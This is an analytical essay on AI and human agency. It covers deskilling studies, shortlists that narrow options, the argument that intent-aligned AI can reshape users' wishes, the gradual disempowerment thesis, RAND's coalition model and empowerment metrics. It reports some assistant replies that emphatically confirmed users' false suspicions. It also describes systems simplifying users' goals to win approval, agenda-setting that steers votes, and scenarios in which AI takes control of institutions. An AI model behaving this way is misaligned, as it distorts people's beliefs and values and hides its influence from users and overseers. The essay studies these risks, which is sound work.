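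Experienced doctors learned to find adenomas before the AI tool existed, but someone who has help from the start may never learn. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils in mathematics classes at a high school in Turkey. Some pupils practised with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version whose instructions were meant to protect learning, and some without AI. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, put the gains in practice at 48 per cent for the standard chatbot and 127 per cent for the protective one. Once the AI was taken away, pupils who had used the standard chatbot did 17 per cent worse than those who had practised without AI.

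Bastani and colleagues found that the protective version removed nearly all of this harm. Still, pupils who had more than doubled their practice scores ended up about level with pupils who had practised alone. A teacher who watched only the practice would have been badly misled about how much they had learned.

A randomised trial from January 2026 suggests that adults learning a new skill face the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to work with an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. People who asked the assistant for explanations learned more than those who had it write the code.

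### The options narrow

A town needs a new clinic, and 40 sites would work. An AI system shows a councillor three of them. She visits all three, thinks about which neighbourhood needs a clinic most, and chooses for her own reasons. She exercises agency in choosing among the three, but the system had already rejected the other 37 sites, and that probably did more to settle the outcome than her choice did.

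Nobody has time to study 40 sites, so councillors have long relied on shortlists. The councillor needs a way to find out what hers leaves out. This is also true when human officials make the list, since they omit things too, sometimes on purpose. She could ask for the criteria, get a second list from someone else, or walk around the town. If she puts all her questions to the system that made the list, she has no independent check on it.

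Her options can narrow without any bad intent. Suppose she twice turned down sites in the north because the bus service was poor. A system built to save her time will learn to leave out northern sites, and it may keep leaving them out after the service improves, so she would never see sites she might now accept.

Personal advice can narrow options even further. When users in Sharma and colleagues' sample asked Claude for moral judgements about their relationships, some replies prescribed a single course of action, such as "you must leave". A friend who knows both partners might say the same, but might also mention counselling, a temporary separation or an honest conversation. The flagged replies also did little to help users work out what they valued.

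People notice a lack of options when they can see it. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which participants felt most in control when they had the most options and least in control when they had only one. But this awareness offers limited protection against shortlists. The councillor sees three sites and feels that she has a choice, but nothing on her screen shows that there were 40.

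### The system shapes what the person wants

A system could also serve a person's wishes faithfully while changing them. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that we should expect this from AI built to do what people intend. A person's wishes have causes, such as habit, advice and the example of other people, and an AI system that the person consults every day becomes another cause. Many plans for safe AI instead treat a person's intent as a fixed target, which the system learns about but does not affect.

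On this account, an intent-aligned system picks the action it expects the person to rate most highly, given what she intends. It can earn a high rating by satisfying a difficult wish or by making her wishes easier to satisfy. Simplifying her wishes often takes less effort, because people with few and predictable wants are easier to please, and the system's objective doesn't penalize it. People would lose agency this way even if the system were truthful, had no hidden goals and never sought power.

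The councillor might start out wanting clinics that are quick, kind and close to home. The system can shorten waiting times but can't do much about kindness. Its weekly reports therefore lead with waiting times, and she praises the good figures. After two years, she thinks of a good clinic as a quick one. She is satisfied, and the system has carried out her instructions every week.

Mitelut and colleagues illustrate their argument with a simulated person who chooses repeatedly among four options that pay equally well in the long run. In the first simulation, one option always pays 1 unit, and another pays 100 units one time in a hundred. A simulated AI observes the results without influencing anything. It still ranks some options above others, because it moves its estimate of an option a tenth of the way towards each new result. One win of 100 can lift an estimate from near 0 to 10, and it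 then takes 22 losses in a row for the estimate to fall below the true average of 1. The four options came first in the AI's ranking 23, 28, 31 and 18 per cent of the time, although the person had no preference among them.

In later simulations, the value that the person places on each option also drifts at random. Without AI, the person keeps using all or most of the options. When the AI begins making recommendations, each one slightly raises the value the person places on the recommended option. This effect is only 1/200 as large as the random influence, yet within 10,000 steps the person uses one option almost exclusively.

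Such a small nudge can matter because random pushes mostly cancel out, while nudges in the same direction add up. If each random push has size 1, 10,000 of them typically move a value by about √10,000 = 100. The same number of nudges of 0.005 moves it by 50, always towards the AI's favourite. The simulated person also collects more reward than before, so a designer who looked only at reward would think the system was working well.

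The simulation assumes that recommendations change what people value, which is the part of the argument that most needs evidence. It shows only how large the consequences could be if that assumption is true.

Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems should score a person's agency separately from her approval. The agency score adds up the worth of all the goals open to her, taking into account how achievable each is. When an action lowers a goal's worth, a penalty factor ζ applies to that goal, so a large gain in one goal cannot offset the loss of the others.

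The published formula doesn't quite do this, because it multiplies ζ by whatever worth the goal has left. Suppose three goals are worth 5, 3 and 2, and an action changes them to 12, 0 and 0. The score is 12 + (ζ × 0) + (ζ × 0) = 12, which is higher than the original total of 10 for any ζ. The penalty disappears when a goal is lost completely. Applying it to the amount lost would fix this. With a factor of 2, for example, the score would be 12 − 2 × (3 + 2) = 2. This correction leaves the main argument intact.

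A more serious objection came from a reader of an online summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. The reader argued that people want several good options and want to choose among them by their own reasoning, so an AI that really learned human values would learn this too. Agency would then be one value among many and need no separate treatment. The summary's author replied that human values are flexible and that biology sets no hard limit on how far they can shrink. If so, after a system has influenced people for years, the values it learns from them may no longer include much concern for having options.

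Much therefore depends on whether the system judges its actions by what the councillor wanted before or after it influenced her. If it uses her earlier wishes, it has no incentive to manipulate what she wants. Mitelut and colleagues simulated something close to this, with an AI that saw only the person's starting values. The person's options still narrowed, though less, presumably because the recommendations kept influencing the person even though the AI no longer responded to the change.

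### Can a system change the intent it serves?

Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence from real users. They count people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This definition is narrower than the usual one, but it separates three ways a conversation might change what someone intends.

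The evidence is strongest for beliefs. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, and about one in 2,100 showed signs that this had happened. Some of these users ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements because of what they had come to believe. Most of them still held the belief when the conversation ended.

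The user usually brought a suspicion, Claude confirmed it emphatically, and the user returned with a bigger one. A woman who becomes convinced in this way that her colleagues are spying on her will form new intentions, such as confronting them. If the AI then helps her write the accusation, it is serving an intention it helped create. Mitelut and colleagues describe this loop, although in these cases it made people's aims more extreme, not simpler.

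There is much less evidence about values. Users often asked Claude who was right in a quarrel and accepted its answer. But in the December sample, Sharma and colleagues found no conversation with signs that a user had made a value judgement that conflicted with their own values. Their method could detect this only if the user noticed the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, so it would miss the councillor, who is happy with her new idea of a good clinic.

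Developers use feedback such as users' ratings to train AI systems. Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received more approval than average, as did those in which a user had visibly adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average only where there were signs that users' actions or value judgements had actually gone wrong, and those signs often included regret. People marked down the harm they recognised, so a system trained on their ratings would not learn from them to avoid the rest.

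If Mitelut and colleagues are right, training for approval should further reduce people's agency. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this using a preference model, which predicts the responses people will like and which developers use to train assistants. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 responses to each, and had the preference model choose among them. Giving it more responses to choose from made little difference to the share of disempowering replies, so it neither pushed Claude towards such replies nor steered it away. The experiment tested only single replies, though, and people's wishes would probably change over many conversations.

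Mitelut and colleagues' premise therefore holds in a limited form. An AI system can change what a person believes, and so what she intends, and it does this in a small fraction of conversations. It could plausibly reshape her deeper values too, since advisers, advertisers and friends do so all the time, but these data don't show that it can. They also fall far short of showing that intent-aligned systems will necessarily deplete agency.

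### Feeling in control

The councillor might not notice if any of this were happening to her. Her sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action and its effects, depends partly on whether the result of the action matches what she predicted. Mitelut and colleagues point out that she can use this comparison to detect whether someone else moved her arm, but not whether someone else influenced her goal.

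In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) measured people's sense of agency in a flight simulator. Thirteen volunteers had to steer an aircraft around other traffic at four levels of automation. At the lowest level, they chose a new heading, set it with a wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. At the second level the computer chose the heading, at the third it also set the heading, and at the highest it did everything while the participants watched. Participants rated how strongly they felt they had caused each manoeuvre. They also estimated the delay between the command and its result, because the delay tends to feel shorter when people have acted voluntarily. On both measures, their sense of agency fell with each increase in automation.

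This is encouraging, because participants at the third level approved a decision that the computer had made, just as the councillor does, and could tell that their part was smaller than at the lower levels. But the levels differed by whole steps, such as who chose the heading, which probably made the difference easy to notice.

The feeling of control is less reliable when a machine's help blends into what the person is doing. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, asked 60 people to follow a moving target on a screen with a joystick. Participants were not told that a computer was reducing their errors by a fixed percentage. When it removed a third of the error, they felt more in control than they did with no help. When it removed 80, 85 or 90 per cent, their ratings did not differ significantly from their ratings without help. Ratings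 fell below that level only when the computer removed 95 per cent or more.

Telling people that they are being helped might not be enough to correct an inflated sense of agency. Ueda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which assistance raised people's sense of agency even though they knew about it. Many uses of AI resemble the joystick more than the autopilot, because the person still does part of the task. Someone who types half a sentence, accepts the AI's ending and likes the result may feel that she wrote it all.

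A little real influence can also be enough to make people accept a system. People often reject an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which people earned money for accurate forecasts and could use either their own or an algorithm's. They were much more willing to use the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustments had to be very small. Participants seemed to want some control, but having more of it made little further difference.

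In these studies the small concession improved people's results, because the algorithm forecast better than they did. The same concession could make people just as willing to accept a bad system. If a supplier let the councillor move any figure in the clinics' budget by up to 2 per cent, she might accept the whole budget more readily, although she still could not open or close a ward. To judge her influence, she would have to look at how much her changes can affect, because her willingness to accept the budget would be a poor guide.

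### Skills that people can afford to lose

Losing a skill does not always reduce agency. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still get where they want to go with GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them, or to act on their values.

Giving up a skill can also free people to make better choices. A councillor who no longer spends her Sundays drawing up staff rotas can visit the clinics and ask patients what they need. Losing some skill may be worthwhile even in colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, more than the 6-point drop in the Polish doctors' detection rate when they worked without it. If the tool were always available and worked that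 well everywhere, patients would benefit overall. But the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from it, and Zhou reports that a trial at her hospital found no benefit either.

Studies of single skills cannot settle whether such a trade is good for agency. They record what people can no longer do, or never learned to do, but not how they used the time they saved. Most are also short. The programmers took their quiz on the same day, and the Polish comparison covered the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. A pupil who does badly in one exam may catch up the following year. A loss might also spread from doing the work to judging it, which a count of polyps would not show. A FutureEd article quotes a researcher, Rismanchian, who worries that pupils' "cognitive surrender" on mathematical word problems might extend to writing and science. The worry is reasonable,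 but an experiment on mathematics alone can't confirm it. None of these studies followed people for years to see whether their aims changed.

The comparison with GPS is also limited, because a driver picks her own destination and can see whether she has arrived, while the councillor can't so easily see whether a waiting list is fair. If she forgets how lists go wrong, she may not notice that a short one leaves out the patients who gave up. She needs to keep that knowledge, and enough contact with patients to form her own view of what the clinics are for. She can safely forget how to draw up a rota, as long as someone in the town still remembers.

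## How a society loses agency without a takeover

A town with skilled staff and attentive councillors can still lose influence over its future if the institutions around it stop needing its people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen to humanity. In its scenario, people permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, although no AI system seizes power or plans to. This would be slower than a sudden takeover, but it might still take just a few years, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*.

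### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues assume that governments, markets and other large systems mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. People keep these systems responsive both through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and simply by taking part. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a company needs staff and customers, so neither can let people's lives get too bad without damaging itself. This influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

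AI could replace the people institutions depend on. Suppose taxes on residents' wages fund 70 per cent of a town's budget. If a tenth of the workers move away in protest, the council loses 7 per cent of its money and has to take notice. Suppose AI systems later do most of the work, a data centre pays most of the tax, and wage taxes fund only 5 per cent of the budget. If a tenth of the workers then leave in protest, the council loses only 0.5 per cent.

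Consumers lose influence in the same way. If households buy 80 per cent of what a company sells, a boycott by a quarter of them cuts its sales by 20 per cent. If households buy only 8 per cent, the same boycott cuts sales by 2 per cent. Residents can still vote the councillors out, but the new council will face the same budget, and the data centre's owners can threaten to take most of it away.

### Losses that feed one another

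Earlier machines pushed people out of some jobs and into others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to outcompete people at nearly everything, including management, which would leave few jobs to move to. Companies that kept people in these roles would lose business to competitors that used AI.

People may first have to compete with other people who use AI. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI assistants could outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well. Economically and culturally important work would then gradually reflect those values less, even while people were still nominally doing it.

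Culture has depended on people to pass it on, which limits the spread of ideas that harm them. A movement that persuaded its followers to stop eating, for example, would end when they died. If AI systems produce and pass on most stories, arguments and fashions, harmful ideas could spread without this limit. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, discussed the possibility of ideas passing from machine to machine with Rob Wiblin on the *80,000 Hours* podcast.

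The state's dependence on its citizens could weaken too. Many "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, give their citizens little say. But even an oil state needs human police officers and soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. A state with automated security forces would not face that risk.

People may struggle to use one of these systems to repair another, for instance by passing laws that protect jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that profit from replacing workers will spend some of the profit on influencing politicians and public opinion. Friendlier laws and attitudes then bring the companies more profit, which buys more influence.

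### Every system can be obeying someone

A society can lose agency even when every AI system honestly follows its instructions. Suppose the owners of a town's packaging plant tell their AI system to cut costs, and it replaces most of the staff. Wage taxes fall, so the council asks its own system to balance the budget, and that system finds a company willing to open a data centre in the town. The company tells its system to secure reliable power, and the system negotiates a contract that gives the data centre priority over homes in a shortage. The residents now have fewer jobs, less influence on the council and less reliable electricity, though nobody asked for these outcomes.

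Aligning each system better with its user would not prevent this, because the harm comes from how the instructions combine. In *Position*, the version of the argument presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks, though they may be getting richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even what they need to live. Suppose the town's economy grows from 100 units to 2,000 while the residents' share falls from 90 per cent to 10 per cent. Their income rises from 90 units to 200, so they can buy more than twice as much of any good whose price has not changed.

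Land is different, because nobody can make much more of it. If everyone bids for the same fields, people with a tenth of the money will get roughly a tenth of the land. The same could happen with electricity if supply grows more slowly than demand. So when a resource is scarce, relative disempowerment can turn into absolute disempowerment, even while average income rises. *Position* links lost influence to possible extinction in this way, because human flourishing takes a lot of resources and people might no longer be able to claim them.

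Much milder outcomes are also possible. Dependence on AI alone does not meet the test for permanent disempowerment in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which requires that people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and permanently lack any realistic way to restore it.

### The RAND model

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, offers a way to track such losses using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group that gets its way whenever all its members agree, whatever everyone else prefers. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to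 them.

AI can change these quantities in three ways. "Human disenfranchisement" means fewer people have a role in decisions, a narrower sense of the word than Bales's. "AI enfranchisement" means AI systems join the groups that decide. "Agenda control" means an AI system has no vote but influences which options reach the people who do.

A council of five that decides by majority vote can illustrate enfranchisement. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are always ten such coalitions. What changes as AI systems take over seats is who belongs to them:

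| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The important step is from two AI members to three, because the AI systems can then outvote the people on the council. Until that step, the people can outvote the AI systems if they agree. Yet it may look no more important than the step before, since each step replaces just one member.

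Agenda control can be even harder to see, because it can work without hiding anything. Suppose that three human councillors can fund only one project, and rank the choices like this:

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clinic | Bus | School |
| B | Bus | School | Clinic |
| C | School | Clinic | Bus |

The clinic beats the bus by two votes to one, the bus beats the school, and the school beats the clinic. An AI system that arranges the votes in two rounds can make any project win by saving it for the second round. For the clinic to win, the system first puts the bus against the school. The bus wins, and then loses to the clinic. People cast all the votes honestly, and every project is put to a vote. This works only when preferences run in a circle. If one project could beat both of the others, it would win in any order.

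### The model's threshold and its assumptions

Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The council with three AI members would reach this state if all three ran on the same model and always voted alike. They would in effect be one voter with three of the five votes, and no human vote could change the outcome.

However, the end state alone does not show that people have lost their agency. A five-person council that requires unanimity fits the description because its only minimal decisive coalition is all five members, yet every member has a veto. A military junta also fits it, without any AI. The definition becomes a warning about AI only when combined with the third measure, who belongs to the coalition.

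In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux describes the threshold less formally, as the point where AI has shaped all the options people see. People may not notice when they cross it, because delegating can feel like a relief each time and, as with the councillor's shortlist of clinic sites, they can't see the missing options. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad each system's authority is. The override rate is hard to interpret by itself, though, because it also falls when the advice gets better.

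Boudreaux gave RAND three reasons why people might be unable to take back power from AI systems. The systems in control would have to decide to return it, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing the systems from so many institutions would be slow and costly. These are empirical assumptions that the mathematics of coalitions cannot establish. The first does not hold if the systems reliably give up authority when told to.

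The assumption about skills has some theoretical support. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a separate model in which good decisions draw on both knowledge that a community shares and knowledge of one's own situation. People who work things out for themselves also add to the shared knowledge. Once AI advice is good enough, they may stop making the effort, and past a tipping point the shared knowledge collapses even though the advice to each person stays good.

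Counting AI members as a loss for people also assumes that these members have different goals from the people who deploy them. If three AI councillors always vote as the mayor tells them, the table shows that people have lost their majority, when in fact the mayor now controls it.

### Would loyal advisers be enough?

An honest and capable AI adviser could warn each resident about all of this. While there was still time to vote against the data centre, it could explain how the project would change the council's incentives. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that this protection is strongest for the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. They want to keep their power, and if alignment works, they can ask a truthful superintelligence whether they are about to lose it. They are also few enough to reach an agreement,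 and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

Kulveit answered the general form of this objection in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*. Companies and states will have AI representatives too, and will be able to pay for much better ones. A person can sometimes outwit a large company now because the company's thinking also happens in human brains. A cheap assistant would have much less chance against the best system a company can buy. A company's AI systems can also share information and work towards one goal, whereas the residents' assistants serve people who want different things. Kulveit thinks personal representatives would help somewhat, but that people would also need a state committed to empowering its citizens.

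This is a good reply on behalf of ordinary residents, but it doesn't explain how the people who direct the companies and states would lose power. The thesis relies on competition to explain that. According to Wiblin, Duvenaud thinks ordinary competition creates a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI is perfectly aligned.

How far competition pushes people out of decisions depends on how much their involvement slows growth. Imagine two companies that start at equal size. One has people approve every major decision and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other leaves decisions to AI and grows by 20 per cent. After 20 years, the first has only 15 per cent of their combined business. If human approval slowed its growth by one percentage point, to 19 per cent, it would still have 46 per cent.

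Even in a fierce race, people might stop making decisions but remain owners. Davidson points out that an owner can stay competitive by letting AI systems make money without oversight, and then keep the money. The owner would be disempowered only if something else went wrong. The systems might be misaligned, or the owner might find, after 20 years without making a decision, that their formal power to revoke the systems' authority has no practical effect. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives good reasons to expect people to make fewer decisions, but much weaker reasons to expect that loyal systems would refuse an order to stop.

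### Ownership and the vote

Davidson also argues that people would keep their economic power as a group. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they earn wages, competition may push their pay down to the cost of running them, because they are easy to copy, and governments can tax anything they earn above that. People would therefore have most of the money to spend, so they would still decide what sold, even if AI systems produced most culture.

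But property rights are only worth something if courts and police enforce them, and a state that no longer needs small shareholders has less reason to protect them. Many people also have little property to protect. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorest half of the world's adults hold about 2 per cent of its wealth. Davidson accepts that economic power would become highly concentrated, so even if this argument holds, humanity could keep its share while most people lose theirs.

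Most people would therefore depend on their votes. A vote has force when officials carry out the result, which they do partly because they need the public's cooperation. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could keep their votes and formal authority while actual power moves elsewhere.

Davidson guesses that a world in which alignment works and everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That ranking seems right, because the few people at the top have the strongest motives and the best means to protect themselves. This doesn't help the town's residents, who lose their say whether decisions pass to AI systems or to 40 shareholders. But recovery is easier under shareholders, because they quarrel, grow old and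 sometimes change their minds, which gives everyone else occasional chances to regain influence.

### Groups that kept power after losing economic weight

Other groups have lost economic importance without losing political power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Farming produces less than 2 per cent of the European Union's output, but agricultural policy takes about a third of the EU's regular budget for 2021 to 2027. Norway also stayed democratic after it became rich from oil.

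These groups still had allies whom the state needed. Workers defend pensions because they expect to draw one, and many have parents who already do. In the future Kulveit and colleagues describe, by contrast, AI takes over the work of nearly everyone, including soldiers and officials, at about the same time, so few people would have leverage to use on others' behalf. Still, the examples show that laws and habits can preserve a group's power long after its economic importance has gone, which could give people time to act.

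The evidence from oil states is also more mixed than the scenario suggests. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades in "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011) and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in "The Big Oil Change" (2014) that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took control of revenues that had mostly gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the effect depends on who collects the money, which supports the thesis. But Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, so the institutions a state starts with probably matter a great deal too.

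In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the thesis contains only feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ so much, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

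This is a good objection to any smooth forecast, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect people to win. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, as Jedlička acknowledges. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios could not yet get good scripts without them. If the thesis is right, strikes will become less effective as AI improves, so resistance has to succeed while employers still need people. That also weakens Davidson's suggestion that society can wait and deal with gradual problems as they emerge, because people may have less power to act by the time they understand the problem better.

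### What would count as evidence

The thesis would gain support if places where governments and companies came to need people less also began to respond less to votes, strikes and boycotts, especially if this happened in the economy, culture and politics together. Failed attempts to take decisions back would be even stronger evidence. The thesis would look much weaker if heavily automated places kept enacting what their voters wanted, even against the interests of AI companies. A fall in workers' share of income would not show whether the thesis is right, because Davidson and Kulveit would both expect it.

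To distinguish gradual disempowerment from a concentration of power, one would have to check whether ministers and major shareholders can still change what AI systems do. If they can, a few people have gained power over everyone else. If they try and fail, even though the systems are supposed to serve them, that supports the strongest version of the gradual disempowerment thesis.

Such comparisons would need a baseline for citizens' influence, which may be lower than the thesis assumes. "Testing Theories of American Politics" (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002. It found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on policy after accounting for the views of the rich and organised interest groups. Other political scientists dispute how much this shows, since rich and average Americans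 usually want the same thing. But if the finding is roughly right, the vote was already weak even while the state still needed nearly everyone's work.

By late 2026, nobody had observed the whole process. Sharma and colleagues connect the evidence from conversations with Claude to the scenario, but that evidence concerns individuals. It can't show whether institutions have become less responsive. In June 2026, Boudreaux told RAND that work on "agency audits", which would test how a new model affects human decision-making, was still under way. There are early signs of the feedback that Jedlička finds missing from the scenario. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought gradual disempowerment to a general audience, though there is no evidence yet that public attention can change how companies and governments use AI.

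## Measuring how much influence people keep

To find out whether AI systems are reducing people's influence, researchers need to measure it in a way that lets them compare different years or towns. The oldest method comes from the mathematics of voting. Newer ones apply to people who give instructions to an AI system instead of voting alongside it. The methods can give very different results because affecting what happens is different from getting what one wants.

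### How often a vote settles the outcome

Suppose a town committee consists of an AI system with three votes and three residents with one vote each. A proposal needs four votes to pass. The AI system has half of the six votes but far more than half of the influence.

The Penrose–Banzhaf index measures influence by how often a voter is pivotal, meaning that the result would change if that voter changed sides. The British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose devised it in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in the 1960s. We calculate it for one voter by listing every combination of the other voters who might vote yes, then counting those in which the voter's own vote decides the result.

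The three residents' votes can fall in eight combinations, from no yes votes to three. If none of them votes yes, the proposal fails whatever the AI system does. In the other seven cases, the AI system's vote decides the outcome, so the system is pivotal in 7 of 8 combinations. A resident is pivotal only when the other members supply exactly three votes, which happens in 1 of 8 combinations, when the AI system votes yes and both other residents vote no. If the three residents had decided by simple majority before the AI system joined, each would have been pivotal whenever the other two disagreed, which is half of the combinations.

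This loss would not be obvious from the results alone. If every member votes at random, the result matches the AI system's vote 15 times in 16 and a given resident's vote 9 times in 16. A resident who gets the result they voted for 9 times in 16 may feel influential, but someone with no vote would get the result they wanted 8 times in 16 by luck.

The residents could regain much of their influence, without any change to the rules, by always voting as a bloc. They would then have three votes to the AI system's three, and nothing could pass without both. The bloc would be pivotal half the time, and so would the AI system, down from 7 times in 8.

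Penrose's index measures the influence that voting rules give each person, but even in ordinary elections, actual influence also depends on how others tend to vote. In a majority vote among 10,000 residents who are each equally likely to vote yes or no, one person's chance of being pivotal is about √(2/(π × 10,000)), or 1 in 125. If each resident instead has a 55 per cent chance of voting yes, that chance is practically zero. The index also doesn't measure agenda control, so an AI system that only chose what the committee voted on would score zero.

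### Influence in bits

Most AI systems that people use have no vote. They receive instructions and act on them, more or less faithfully. In 2005, the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that fits this situation, which they called empowerment. It is the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of the mutual information between a person's actions A and the later state of the world S:

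empowerment = max I(A; S)

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If knowing which button a councillor pressed doesn't help us predict what happened next, the mutual information is zero. When nothing is left to chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results that the available actions can produce, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains. Four buttons give log₂ 4 = 2 bits if each has a different effect, and zero bits if they all do the same thing.

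Suppose a councillor can ask for a new clinic in the north or in the south, and an AI system carries out her choice with probability p and otherwise builds the clinic in the other place. Her empowerment is 1 − h(p) bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about the clinic's location that remains once we know what she asked for. If the system follows her choice 90 per cent of the time, h is about 0.47, so she has 0.53 bits and has lost nearly half of her empowerment. If it follows her choice 50 per cent of the time, she has none, because the clinic is equally likely to be built in either place whatever she asks for.

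A system that always does the opposite of what a person asks leaves her one full bit of empowerment, as much as a perfectly obedient system does. If she knows about the reversal, she can ask for the south to get the north, but otherwise she asks for what she wants and gets the opposite. Her empowerment is the same either way because the formula doesn't include what she wants or knows. Empowerment therefore differs from Sen's effective power, which requires outcomes to follow a person's wishes.

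Her influence also depends on how the system fails. If it follows her choice 90 per cent of the time and otherwise builds nothing, she has 0.9 bits, compared with 0.53 if it otherwise builds the clinic in the wrong place. A missing clinic is a visible failure, but a clinic in the wrong place looks just like one she might have asked for.

Because its definition takes a maximum, empowerment measures what people could do. The council that approves whatever goals its AI system proposes has full empowerment, because a different vote would have had a different effect. Researchers who train AI systems often use "effective empowerment", which replaces the maximum with the choices people actually make. But effective empowerment falls to zero for anyone who always makes the same choice, so it gives the same score to a councillor who defends the night bus every year on principle and one who approves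 every budget without reading it.

### Counting the goals people can reach

Empowerment can also be high because people have many options they don't care about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with a person who has four possible goals, three turns in which to act, and a robot that can set up her surroundings in two ways. In the first, she has seven switches unrelated to her goals. She can flip one switch or none on each turn, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. In the second, she can reach one of her four goals on one of the three turns, or reach none, which makes 13 possibilities, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would give her the switches, although she could then reach none of her goals.

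Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count reachable goals instead. For each goal that a person might have, they estimate the probability V that she would reach it if she tried. They then raise each probability to a power ζ, add up the results and take the logarithm:

W = log₂ Σ V^ζ

Someone who can reliably reach any one of eight goals has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of influence. Heitzig and Potham raise each probability to the power ζ, where ζ is greater than 1 and often 2, so that reliable choices count for more than gambles. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

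The two measures give quite different results for the councillor and her clinic, if she takes the system at its word and simply asks for the place she wants:

| How often the system follows her choice | Empowerment (bits) | Goal-based power, ζ = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 1 |
| 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 50% of the time | 0 | −1 |
| Never | 1 | Minus infinity |

In the last row she cannot reach either goal, so the sum is zero and its logarithm is negative infinity. If she knew that the system reversed her requests, her goal-based power would return to 1 bit. The measure depends on what she understands as well as what the system does. This seems right, because telling people how a machine works can give them more power over it.

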